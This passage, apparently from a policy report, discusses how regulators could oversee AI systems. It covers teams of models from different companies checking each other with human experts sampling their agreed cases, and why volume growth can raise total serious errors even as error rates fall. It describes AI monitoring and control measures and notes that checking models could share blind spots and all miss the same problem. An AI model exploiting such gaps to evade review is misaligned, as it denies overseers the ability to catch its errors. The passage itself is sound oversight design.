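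Other AI systems could take over some of the checking. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies made fewer harmful recommendations than models that reviewed their own work, as long as a strong model made the final decision. Models from different companies probably make partly different mistakes. They could still all miss the same problem, so a regulator would need human experts to check a random sample of cases where all the models agree.

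Passing a test at one scale does not make a system safe at another. To be 95 percent confident that a serious error happens less than once in 1,000 cases, a regulator needs about 3,000 cases in a row without one. Once the system is in use, the number of cases may grow faster than the error rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. The agency is then more accurate on each application but approves 50 percent more harmful ones. It would still meet a limit on the error rate, so the rule that loosens review should also limit the total number of serious errors and bring the reviewers back when the system exceeds that limit.
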